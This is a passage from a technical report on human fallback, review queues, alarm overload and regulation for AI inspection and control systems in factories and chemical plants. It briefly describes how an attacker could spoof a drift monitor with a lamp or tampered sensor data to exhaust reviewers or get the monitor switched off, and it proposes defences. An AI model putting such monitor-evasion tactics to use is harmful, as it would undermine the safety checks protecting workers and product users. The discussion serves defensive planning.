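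The AI ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, according to Yokogawa (2022), the control company that supplied it. It had learned by trial and error on a simulator. The companies checked it against past operating data, including how it handled periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data, asking veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators entered the AI's valve settings by hand before the companies let it control the valves directly. This manual step resembles the brake plant's trial runs, in which the new model's decisions don't yet take effect.

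The results look good, though all the accounts come from the companies involved. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of stable control while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, using 40% less steam than manual control. This is evidence that the AI handled seasonal changes, but not that the fallback works, since the fallback matters only when the AI can't handle the conditions.

The plant kept its emergency shutdown system and its interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and the companies planned responses to an AI malfunction. In the customer story, staff say they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. The public accounts don't give the conditions for doing this or how often it happened. According to the 2022 release, "basically, no human intervention was required", which could mean that staff never intervened or that they did so a few times.

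One employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators were evidently watching closely, but an operator who has to phone for permission doesn't have the authority that everyone on the shift has under the brake plant's table. In a faster process, the call might also take too long.

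The accounts also differ on how the AI returned to service after maintenance. The 2023 release reports that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a routine shutdown. The customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. They may be describing different changes. In either case, engineers need to check that the plant still behaves as it did before the shutdown, and a new version also needs its own trial.

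When interviewed, the staff were building another model and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work. This is a sensible precaution against a bad update, but it may not help if the column itself changes, because both models could then be wrong.

Stopping the AI is the last resort short of a shutdown, but it would not be simple. In the Simplex design, a verified automatic controller takes over, but conventional automation had never managed these two valves, so "normal operation" would mean operators working them by hand again. By the company's own figure, that could use about two-thirds more steam. Operators would also need practice, and none of the three accounts mentions drills in which they take the column back from the AI.

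## What the fallback costs and how it breaks under load

If the chemical plant's operators took back control of their column, the main expense would be steam. On the brake line, the fallback mainly takes up the time of the line's only reviewer.

### The review queue

At the usual 2% rate, the model holds 24 castings an hour, which take up 40% of the reviewer's time. If drift raises the rate to 8%, 96 castings arrive each hour, she clears 60, and the backlog grows by 36. After an eight-hour shift, 288 castings are waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly five hours. Once the rate returns to 2%, she needs another eight hours to clear the backlog while keeping up with new castings. If 10 of the 60 castings she reviews each hour are seeds, the backlog at the 8% rate grows by 46 an hour, and the 300-casting rack is full after six and a half hours.

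Waits become long well before the reviewer is fully occupied, because castings arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals are random and review times vary widely around an average of one minute, the average wait is

Wait in minutes = u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of her time that reviews take up. The table also gives the wait if castings arrive in groups of ten, as they might when a bad patch of metal goes through the moulds.

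| Share held | Castings an hour | Time in use | Average wait, arriving singly | Average wait, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 40% | 40 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 4% | 48 | 80% | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 4.5% | 54 | 90% | 9 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 4.9% | 59 | 98% | 49 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 8% | 96 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When the reviewer is busy 98% of the time, she has little more than one spare minute an hour. If ten unexpected castings arrive, she needs about eight hours to catch up, and more will probably arrive in the meantime. A manager who sees her coping at 90% may not realise how small an increase in work would overwhelm her.

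Drift makes arrivals much less regular because castings from the same melt share the same surface. An average of 8% over a shift could therefore mean seven hours at 2% and one hour at 50%. In that hour, 600 castings arrive for review and the rack fills in 33 minutes. By the end of the hour, the backlog is 540 castings, which takes 15 hours to clear.

### When falling back is worth the cost

Suppose harmful drift would add one escape an hour, which costs 1,000 in the units used for Chow's rule. The fallback adds 36 reviews at 2 each and 20 false rejects at 20 each, or 472 an hour. (This leaves out the extra X-rays.) The plant pays the 472 whether or not the flag is right, but it avoids the 1,000 only if the drift really is harmful. Falling back is therefore worthwhile when

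Chance that the flag is right × share of harm prevented × 1,000 > 472

The flag has to be right more than 47% of the time if the fallback prevents all the harm, and more than 59% of the time if the fallback prevents only 80% of it.

Many flags won't be that reliable. With 50 charts and a CUSUM limit of 9, the plant gets a false alarm about every 43 hours, or 17 a month. If harmful drift occurs once a month, only about 5.6% of flags are right. A single chart with the same limit gives a false alarm every 90 days, so about 75% of its flags would be right, provided it detects the drift. This is why CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of real ones. Because the plant requires five clean hours before it relaxes the checks, each false flag costs at least 2,360.

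These calculations depend heavily on the cost of an escape. *DVQI* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the inspection company DarwinAI, gives a labour rate of $33.78 an hour at one electronics manufacturer. At that rate, a one-minute review costs 56 cents, so an escape that costs 500 times as much comes to about $280. That is reasonable if a later station catches the casting, but far too low if a brake fails on the road. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) also distinguishes a first screening followed by another inspection from a last check before the product leaves.

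If one escape in 5,000 leads to an accident that costs 50 million units, or about $14 million, the average cost of each escape rises by 10,000 units. The break-even point then falls from 47% to 4.3%, or to 5.4% if the fallback prevents 80% of the harm, so even the 50 charts, with their 17 false alarms a month, are only just worth acting on. But nobody has measured the one-in-5,000 rate. If it were one in 50,000, the flag would have to be right 24% of the time to be worth acting on, and at one in 500, less than 0.5% of the time. Accidents are too rare for a plant to settle this with more data from the line, so it has to decide how much risk it will accept.

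Stopping the line prevents all the harm but costs far more. At $18,000 an hour, the low end of GE Appliances' estimate, stopping comes to about 64,000 units. The table shows the average hourly cost of each choice when the flag has a 50% chance of being right.

| If the flag is right | Carry on | Fall back | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra escape, no risk of an accident, 80% of harm prevented | 500 | 572 | 64,000 |
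| One extra escape, with the risk of an accident, 80% prevented | 5,500 | 1,572 | 64,000 |
| 20 hidden pores, with the risk of an accident, 5% prevented | 110,000 | 105,000 | 64,000 |

Carrying on is slightly cheaper in the first row. In the last row, the porous castings score 0.99, so a higher cut-off doesn't hold them, and the fallback catches only the one in 20 that the plant X-rays. Stopping is therefore the cheapest choice there. If the fallback had prevented 80% of the harm, it would have cost about 22,500, a third of the cost of stopping.

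### Review loads and false calls in real factories

Public figures for the cost of a fallback episode are hard to find, but some factories have reported how much work their inspection systems create in normal use. In electronics manufacturing, a camera system checks soldered circuit boards and sends suspect ones to a person. Pfab and Rothering (2025), both at Siemens, studied data from such a line in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* and published the data and code. About 99% of the flagged soldering points were sound, so finding one defect took roughly 100 reviews. At the brake plant's costs, 100 reviews would still be worthwhile, since they cost 200 in total and an escaped defect costs at least 1,000. But people are most likely to miss defects when defects are this rare.

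A low false-alarm rate can still create a lot of work for staff. In one month, DarwinAI's system inspected 5.7 million components on 9,218 boards, with a reported false-positive rate of 0.11%. If that rate is per component, the system raised about 6,270 false alarms, or 264 a day, which is about 13 for each of the 473 defective boards it caught that month.

Chung and colleagues also report that the system was available 99.6% of the time and ran for an average of 356 hours between breakdowns. They say manual inspection takes from a few minutes to more than ten per board. At five minutes each, the line's 388 boards a day would take 32 hours to inspect by hand, a day's work for four people. These are the vendor's own figures, from a month it selected.

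*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports weaker results from a pilot at a Silverline kitchen hood factory. The defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on the white version of the hood. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often during inspection. This reduces their workload, as the developers say, but it also gives them less practice at spotting defects, a skill that a fallback would depend on.

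Most published numbers for medicines are percentage improvements reported by manufacturers. The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing Sterile Drug Quality with AI-Driven Inspection* reports that combining people with an AI model cut false rejects of vials by 84% at Thermo Fisher's site in Monza, Italy. A summary, The Medicine Maker's *Clinical Report*, also reports a saving of 60 hours per batch. Without the original reject rate, readers can't work out from either figure how many vials a reviewer would have to check if the model had to be switched off.

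Pathak (2025), in *Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection*, describes an AstraZeneca product whose inspection machine wrongly rejected vials because it mistook flaws in the glass for contaminants, especially in vials with a lot of empty space. Several contractors investigated, and a simple fix roughly halved the false rejects. According to *Automated Visual Inspection*, false rejects also occur because machines can detect much smaller particles than people can. In that case, a reviewer who overrules the machine may be passing a vial with a real particle in it.

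### Alarm overload

Flags also take up the time of the people who respond to them. In the chemical industry, the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, set limits on this. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists their limits side by side.

| For each operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
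| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

The average target is low because an operator is expected to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. An alarm flood starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. According to the guide, these limits suit large process plants with central control rooms, so a casting plant would have to adapt them. They come from the third edition of EEMUA 191, and a plant should check them against the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

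Many control rooms have exceeded the limits. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), about four in ten of 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants averaged more than two alarms per ten minutes, even in normal operation. About a third averaged less than one, and a quarter averaged one or two.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests of these limits at Louisiana State University. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked on a simulator for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when they had only 20 seconds for each. A queue formed, and they kept up with the urgent alarms by spending less time on the others. The official limits therefore look cautious, but these operators had nothing else to do, while a shift manager on the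 brake line also has to run the line.

The 50 drift charts would normally stay well within the alarm-rate limits. Even at a CUSUM limit of 5, together they raise a false alarm only every 47 minutes. But a new alloy could set off most of them within a few minutes, which is a flood by any of these definitions. The software should combine the flags into one incident and list the affected charts under it.

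Operators who get too many alarms often switch some off. ISA-18.2 allows for this with "shelving", which silences an alarm for a limited time. On the brake line, shelving a flag should silence the sound but leave the stricter checks in place. People also stop noticing a flag that has been up for days. The IChemE guide calls an alarm stale after about 24 hours and rates more than 20 stale alarms as poor.

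### Milford Haven, 1994

These problems combined in the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no proper overview of the process, and the number of alarms made operators respond less effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

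The refinery did not use a trained model, and nobody can say how much the alarms alone contributed to the accident, because poor maintenance and an unassessed modification also played a part. The accident is still relevant to a factory fallback because the operators were the last safeguard, and they had too much information, some of it wrong, and a reason to keep going. A reviewer with a smeared image, a full rack and a production target is in much the same position.

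### Rushed reviews and automatic acceptance

To keep up with 96 castings an hour, the brake reviewer would have to judge each one in about 37 seconds. If one in 20 is defective, she sees about five defective castings an hour. With a full minute for each casting, she catches 80% and misses one. If rushing cuts her catch rate to 60%, she misses two, and the extra escape costs at least 1,000. Rushing clears the backlog, so the fallback appears to be working better than before. A rushed reviewer is also more likely to agree with the model's answer if she can see it.

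The failure is worse if the software accepts any casting that has waited too long for review. A programmer might add this timeout to keep a full queue from blocking the line. If 96 castings arrive each hour and 60 are reviewed, the other 36 eventually time out. About two of those 36 are defective, and the plant ships them even though the software had flagged them as doubtful.

| What happens to the 36 castings | Cost an hour |
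|---|---|
| The software accepts them | 1,800 |
| The software rejects them | 684 |
| They stay in locked storage | Storage now, and 72 for reviews later |

Rejecting castings is cheaper than accepting them when more than about 2% are defective, even without counting the risk of an accident. Storing them is cheapest while there is room. The plant should therefore set the timeout to hold or reject castings, and test it by deliberately overflowing the queue with castings it plans to scrap.

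Timeouts can also be part of settings that nobody associates with safety. If the review software crashes, for example, the conveyor may let an item through because no answer arrived. CISA's guidance recommends adding such failure states to a plant's existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system.

### Cut-offs that drift back down

A long review queue puts pressure on the shift manager to lower the confidence cut-off. In an ordinary hour, lowering it from 0.97 back to 0.90 cuts reviews from 60 to 24 and raises errors among automatic decisions from three to seven. She sees the queue shorten at once but may not learn of the extra escapes for weeks.

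Pfab and Rothering's experiment shows that a reasonable-looking cut-off can fail badly. They trained models to filter out false calls before the boards reached a person, aiming to remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects. Two models met both targets on average when tested on data from the same period as the training data. The researchers then applied them to five later stretches of production.

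| | Target | Balanced random forest | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects let through | 1% at most | 5% to 9% | 10% to 15% |
| False calls removed | 40% at least | 42% to 78% | 40% to 76% |

The filter kept most of its labour savings but lost its protection against escapes. A manager watching only the reviewers' workload would have considered the system a success. Pfab and Rothering found clear changes in the data over time, although drift may not explain the whole failure. The cut-offs were unstable from the start, and even in the first test some training runs probably missed the target. The researchers add that a plant using such a filter would have trouble noticing the failure, because people no longer check the items it removes.

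Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results makes loosening look safer than it is. XGBoost, another model tested, could have removed 92.5% of the false calls within the 1% limit if the best cut-off had been chosen in hindsight. With a cut-off chosen beforehand, it scored only 0.16 on a measure that gives no credit for saved work when a run exceeds the limit. A shift manager who lowers a cut-off because last month's castings would have been fine is making the same mistake.

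Some systems make informal changes easy. DarwinAI's lets operators adjust the sensitivity for each component during inspection. Its false-positive rate was 1.72% in internal tests and 0.11% in the factory. Chung and colleagues credit operator feedback for the improvement. They may be right, but lowering the sensitivity would also reduce false alarms, while letting more defects escape. They report an overall escape rate of 3.7% but don't give one for the factory, so we can't tell whether lower sensitivity contributed.

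Reducing false alarms is a legitimate aim. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* cites a filter that raised one detector's F1 score from 46% to 78%, but warns that filtering too aggressively can suppress genuine defects. On the brake line, anyone should be able to raise the cut-off, but only the quality engineer should be able to lower it, after a test on known defects. The software should log every change with a name and a reason. If one person is responsible for both the day's output and the cut-off, that person will probably lower the cut-off.

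### Confusion about the active level

Suppose the software raises the cut-off at 13:50, ten minutes before the shift changes. The outgoing manager forgets to mention it, and the X-ray technician on the new shift keeps X-raying one casting in 200 instead of one in 20. The screen shows "raised cut-off", so everyone else assumes the extra X-rays are happening.

If 20 porous castings an hour are getting past the model, doing six X-rays an hour instead of 60 cuts the chance of finding at least one from 64% to about 10%. The effect on the exit rule is even worse, because the chance of five clean hours in a row rises from 0.6% to about 60%. The plant would probably return to normal while porous castings were still getting past the model, and its records would seem to justify the decision.

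CISA recommends written procedures for interventions and clear roles, partly to avoid confusion over who is responsible during an incident. The display also matters, as the valve at Milford Haven shows. The screen by the brake line should show how many castings the plant has actually X-rayed in the past hour and the cut-off the model is actually using. If either doesn't match the active level, the software should raise an alarm and stop counting clean hours.

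### False alarms on purpose

Anyone who knows how the flag works can trigger at least five hours of stricter checks by shining a lamp at the brake line's camera for one minute. The lamp makes about 20 of the 100 castings in a five-minute brightness average look bright. If each looks as bright as the new alloy, the average rises by six of its own standard deviations, enough to pass a CUSUM limit of 5 at once.

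An attacker could also provoke false drift flags through the network by changing the sensor data. The aim might be to slow production, or to fill the review queue so that a rushed reviewer passes a bad batch. Repeated false alarms could also lead the plant to raise the limit or switch the monitor off, and real drift would then go unnoticed. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures, and advises operators to watch for such attempts. It doesn't describe a case of someone provoking false drift flags in a factory, so for now the threat is plausible but undocumented.

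The 30 reference castings are a good first defence, because they would also look too bright. A second light sensor on a separate network would help distinguish a lamp from tampered data. The plant shouldn't program the software to ignore flags after several false ones, because an attacker could then disable the monitor by setting it off often enough.

### Ways to relieve the queue

The plant has five main ways to deal with a queue that is growing too fast. The table compares them in two cases, when drift raises the share of held castings to 8% and when every casting is unfamiliar.

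| Response | 96 castings held an hour | All 1,200 held |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the line | Half speed leaves 48 reviews an hour and a four-minute wait | The line runs at a twentieth of its speed at most |
| Rank castings by harm | The 36 least important wait | 1,140 wait |
| Quarantine the excess | The rack lasts 8 hours 20 minutes | The rack lasts 16 minutes |
| Call in one trained reserve | The average wait drops below two minutes | 1,080 an hour remain unreviewed |
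| Stop | No new castings | No new castings |

A trained reserve reviewer is the best way to handle a moderate overload. At DarwinAI's labour rate, a second reviewer costs about $34 an hour, while running at half speed could cost $9,000 if the loss is proportional to GE's figure for a full stop. But the reserve has to be qualified on the new alloy, and a test in calm conditions may not show whether they can cope with an overload. In the Louisiana State experiments, students were as fast as professionals at ten alarms per ten minutes, but took about twice as long at 20. Sharing one reserve between several lines also fails if the lines all buy from the same supplier, because they will all need that person at the same time.

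Ranking the castings takes almost no effort, but the plant shouldn't rank them by the model's own score, which drift may have made meaningless. It can rank by what a defect would do, for example by putting castings with marks near a mounting bolt ahead of those with marks on an outer edge. Grouping alarms by priority helped the students at 20 alarms per ten minutes, but helped the professionals less. Chemical Processing suggests this may be because only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority, against a third of the students'. Ranking doesn't reduce the total work, so if the overload continues, the reviewer never reaches the castings at the bottom of the list. The reviewer should check a few of those at random each hour.

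Slowing the line works immediately, but it can change the product. Metal that spends longer in the furnace or cools differently in the mould may develop new defects, so the plant should try the slower speed in advance and X-ray the results. Quarantine is safe as long as there is room to store the castings, and it suits a short episode, but it only postpones the reviews. After several hours, the plant may have more suspect castings than it can ever check.

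If every casting is unfamiliar, only stopping the line, or nearly stopping it, will keep unreviewed castings from piling up. Getting someone to do this is hard because the cost of a stop is certain and immediate, while the harm it prevents may never happen. The brake plant can make the decision easier by agreeing in advance on when to stop, such as when the rack is 80% full and no reserve reviewer is on the way. When 8% of castings are held, that gives the shift manager more than six and a half hours to find another reviewer. After a complete change of alloy, she has less than 13 minutes, so the software should stop the line if she hasn't acted by the time the rack is full.

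## What regulators and standards require

The brake plant chose nearly every number in its fallback, including the 0.97 cut-off, the five clean hours and the full rack that stops the line. No regulator prescribes them. Several documents cover parts of such a fallback, but their legal force varies.

| Document | Force | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on drug manufacturing (21 CFR 211) | Binding | Medicines sold in the US | In force |
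| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | Machines sold or first used in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding | Listed uses and products | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft | AI in medicine manufacturing | Final text due to reach the European Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| CISA and partner agencies' guidance | Voluntary | AI in industrial control | Published 3 December 2025 |
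| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | AI in safety functions | Published 2024 |

The draft annex comes closest to describing the fallback, although it would apply only to medicines.

### Draft Annex 22: which inputs a model may judge

Annex 22 would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). EU law requires medicine makers to follow GMP, and inspectors use the guide to judge whether they do, so the annex, if finalised, would carry far more weight than ordinary advice. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between inspectorates. Drapeau adds that companies exporting to the EU must meet EU GMP wherever their factories are.

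PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning, such as the virtual-metrology correctors that update after every wafer, should not make critical decisions about medicines, and neither should generative AI.

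Under clause 3.1, the company should describe the data the model will receive, including all common and rare variations. Suppose a company inspects glass vials with a camera, and its description lists two glass suppliers. Vials from a third supplier are outside the described range, even if a drift chart shows no change. The company can know this when it orders the vials, before any reach the camera.

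The test data then have to represent that whole range, including every relevant subgroup, with "adequate statistical confidence", for which the draft gives no figure. For example, if vials can have six kinds of defect and come from two suppliers, there are 12 subgroups. To show with 95% confidence that the model catches more than 95% of the defects in one subgroup, a company needs to test 59 defective vials and have the model catch every one. Testing all 12 subgroups this way takes 708 defective vials, and a third supplier would add 354. Most companies would have to make many of these vials on purpose, since the draft discourages using generative AI to produce test data.

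The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry body, objected that people could take "full sample space" to mean every possible input. Its replacement wording still includes common, rare and edge cases, so the two sides are closer on this point than the objection suggests. ISPE also worries that the clause's requirement for "in-depth knowledge of the process" would keep AI out of new processes.

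### Performance no worse than the process replaced

Clause 4.3 requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. This is hard to apply even for a company that has measured its inspectors, because the comparison can depend on the measure used. The weapons inspectors in See's study caught 85% of defective parts and rejected 35% of good ones. A model that caught 80% and rejected 4% would miss more defects but reject far fewer good parts. The draft lists several possible measures and leaves the choice to an expert in the process. For an injectable medicine, the safest reading is that the model has to catch at least as high a share of defects as the inspectors, regardless of how many good vials it saves.

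The clause can also set a low bar. If inspectors miss a fifth of the defects, a model that does the same would pass.

ISPE wants the comparison required only where it can be made directly, because introducing AI may change the process so much that the old figures are no longer meaningful. That limit is reasonable for a process with no manual predecessor, but a company could also use it to avoid an unflattering comparison. On drift, ISPE asked for a stricter rule that would have companies take it into account when they set the criteria and have a full plan before testing starts. The draft applies clause 4.3 only at acceptance. A company could go further and use the same baseline to trigger its fallback, so that people take over once the model does worse than they did.

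### Cut-offs and "undecided" results

Under clause 9.2, models should have an appropriate threshold so that they classify only when suitable. If the confidence score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided". The draft doesn't specify a score or require either the "undecided" option or calibration. It also doesn't address confident errors, such as a model classifying a cracked vial as "good" with a confidence score of 0.99.

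Clause 6.3 of the draft may do more to stop companies from choosing cut-offs to suit their test results. It requires them to record which data they used for testing, when and how many times, so an inspector could see that someone had tried five cut-offs on one set of vials and kept the one that passed.

Drapeau argues that confidence scores don't carry over to generative models. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, which measures how well the text fits the patterns it has learned. Suppose a model writes in a draft sterilisation record that the load spent 15 minutes at 121°C. Those are standard values, so the model may give them a high probability even if this load reached only 115°C. A cut-off on that probability would let the false sentence through, and might hold back a true sentence that reported an unusual temperature.

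The argument is strong for free text but weaker when a language model only has to choose between "accept" and "reject". A company can compare those choices with known answers and calibrate the scores, as it would for any other classifier. Drift can still break the calibration. The draft's ban on generative AI also makes no exception for such tasks. ISPE suggests judging generative models by measures such as the Brier score, relevance and coherence. Coherence would be a poor safeguard for the sterilisation record, because the false sentence in it is coherent.

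### Retesting and drift monitoring

Clause 10.1 puts the model and the whole process around it under change control. The company has to document any change, including a change to the physical objects that the model examines, and evaluate whether the model needs a retest. It has to fully justify any decision not to retest. The new glass would trigger this clause even if the vials looked the same on camera. Clause 10.2 also requires measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model. If the company treats the confidence cut-off as part of the model's configuration, those measures would also reveal that a manager had quietly lowered it.

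Two clauses cover monitoring. Clause 10.3 requires the company to monitor the model's performance regularly to detect changes in the system, such as a failing lamp. Clause 10.4 requires it to check whether the inputs are still within the described range and to define metrics for drift. Neither clause sets a limit for those metrics or specifies what should happen when the inputs drift, so a company could meet the literal wording of clause 10.4 by charting drift without ever acting on it.

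ISPE proposed merging the two clauses and monitoring inputs only "where appropriate". This would weaken the draft, because the two kinds of monitoring detect different failures.

### Human review in the draft

The draft's main clauses on reviewers apply when a model advises a person and the company has reduced its testing of the model. Clause 3.3 requires the company to describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of the review. People may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model.

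The consultant Sachin Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that, under the draft, a company may test the model less if it monitors the reviewer more. The draft doesn't address a fully tested model that later meets unfamiliar inputs. But the earlier tests didn't cover those inputs, so by the same logic the company should have a person review every decision the model makes about them until it has retested the model on them.

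ISPE calls clause 10.5 too prescriptive and would rather have automated monitoring flag anomalies so that experts review only those. This is essentially the same as the fallback on the brake line, and it depends just as heavily on anomalies being flagged correctly.

A case from Bhandari's work shows a weakness in both approaches. A client's AI tool classified the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, and the quality team approved each classification. Every one looked plausible. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that one site's deviations had never received a "high" rating. The tool's training data came from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings when it didn't find them.

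If 10% of deviations normally deserve a high rating, 20 in a row without one would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and 40 in a row only 1.5%. A chart of results by site could reveal the problem after a few dozen cases, while a reviewer who sees one case at a time might never notice it. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site not covered by its training data.

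### The status of the draft

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE's broadest complaint was that "critical" is a yes-or-no label with no clear definition of "direct impact", whereas risk comes in degrees. It prefers a graduated approach, such as the one in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft from January 2025, which sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for a particular use.

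EMA held a workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In the draft agenda, industry speakers had sessions on adaptive and probabilistic models and on human oversight. EMA expected a report with the experts' input. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models.

The EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission a final text of the annex, and schedules the group's last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November. The annex was still a consultation draft when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article on 4 November. Once the Commission receives the final text, it still has to publish it. The software vendor Scilife notes that companies should follow Annex 11, the existing rules on computerised systems, until the new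 annex applies.

### The FDA's letter to Purolea

The US has no equivalent of Annex 22, but its general rules already require human review. Under 21 CFR 211.192, a company's quality unit must review and approve production records before a batch is released. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the investigation must extend to other batches that the same problem may have affected. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that such rules are flexible enough to cover AI without naming it.

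The FDA sent *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, on 2 April, after an inspection in October 2025. The letter calls the company's drugs adulterated because it made, packed or held them under insanitary conditions, and lists significant violations of manufacturing rules. The company's use of AI was one of several problems. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that Purolea had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and had apparently used these documents without further review. According to Drapeau, the FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures.

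Purolea also hadn't validated its manufacturing process, so it had no evidence that the process reliably made what it should. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* quotes the company's explanation: "The AI never told us it was required." A reviewer who only checked the documents for mistakes could have missed this too, because she would have had to compare them with the regulations to see what was missing.

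The letter shows that the FDA will hold a company responsible for AI-written documents that nobody properly reviewed. It doesn't show how good a review has to be, since the company seems to have done almost none. The AI also didn't inspect any product, so the case offers no guidance on drift, confidence cut-offs or reviewers who miss defects. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney says the letter doesn't mean the agency is against AI.

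Earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether a system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). The Purolea letter, which some accounts wrongly call the first about AI, extends the FDA's scrutiny to AI in manufacturing and quality. Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

### CISA's voluntary guidance

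The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers industrial control in any sector, including the brake plant's. It advises going back to non-AI systems when the AI's outputs drop below performance or safety limits, but it gives no values for those limits. A plant following this advice should also monitor the AI's inputs, since outputs can look normal during drift.

The guidance recommends limiting direct control by AI unless a person is involved, because such control can go wrong before operators notice. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the machine's state can trigger human intervention when AI changes the control logic. The guidance also warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

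The agencies want a way to bypass the AI and return the process to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise buyers to specify when AI features can be disabled and to keep that control with the operator. Such a term would have been useful at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, where operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. A bypass also requires people who can still run the process, so the guidance suggests that staff maintain their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses.

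### The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. Article 26 requires a company using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system endangers health or safety.

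Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. But the AI Act doesn't apply directly to machinery under the provisional deal of 7 May 2026, described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation, so human-oversight duties for machines will depend on what it adopts.

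The Machinery Regulation applies to new machines from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, but its wording is unclear on whether this includes a model that no longer learns. A plant that substantially modifies a machine, for example by adding an AI controller that creates a new hazard, can take on the manufacturer's duties.

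This is how the two laws would probably apply to four factory systems.

| System | AI Act's high-risk duties | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that accepts or rejects brake castings | Probably none | Covers the safety of the inspection machine, not the accuracy of its decisions |
| Model that stops a press when it sees a hand | No direct application under the May deal | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
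| AI safety device on a pressure vessel | Probably, from 2 August 2028 | Usually not, because another law covers the vessel |
| Software that assigns castings to reviewers according to their past errors | Possibly, from 2 December 2027, as a system that allocates work | No |

Annex III includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or evaluates their performance. Learned deferral relies on each reviewer's record, so it might be covered even though the inspection camera isn't.

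Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but the category covers services such as electricity, water and road traffic. A brake factory is in CISA's critical manufacturing sector but is not critical infrastructure under the AI Act. Some boundaries are still unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, and that MedTech Europe, a trade association, saw legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules.

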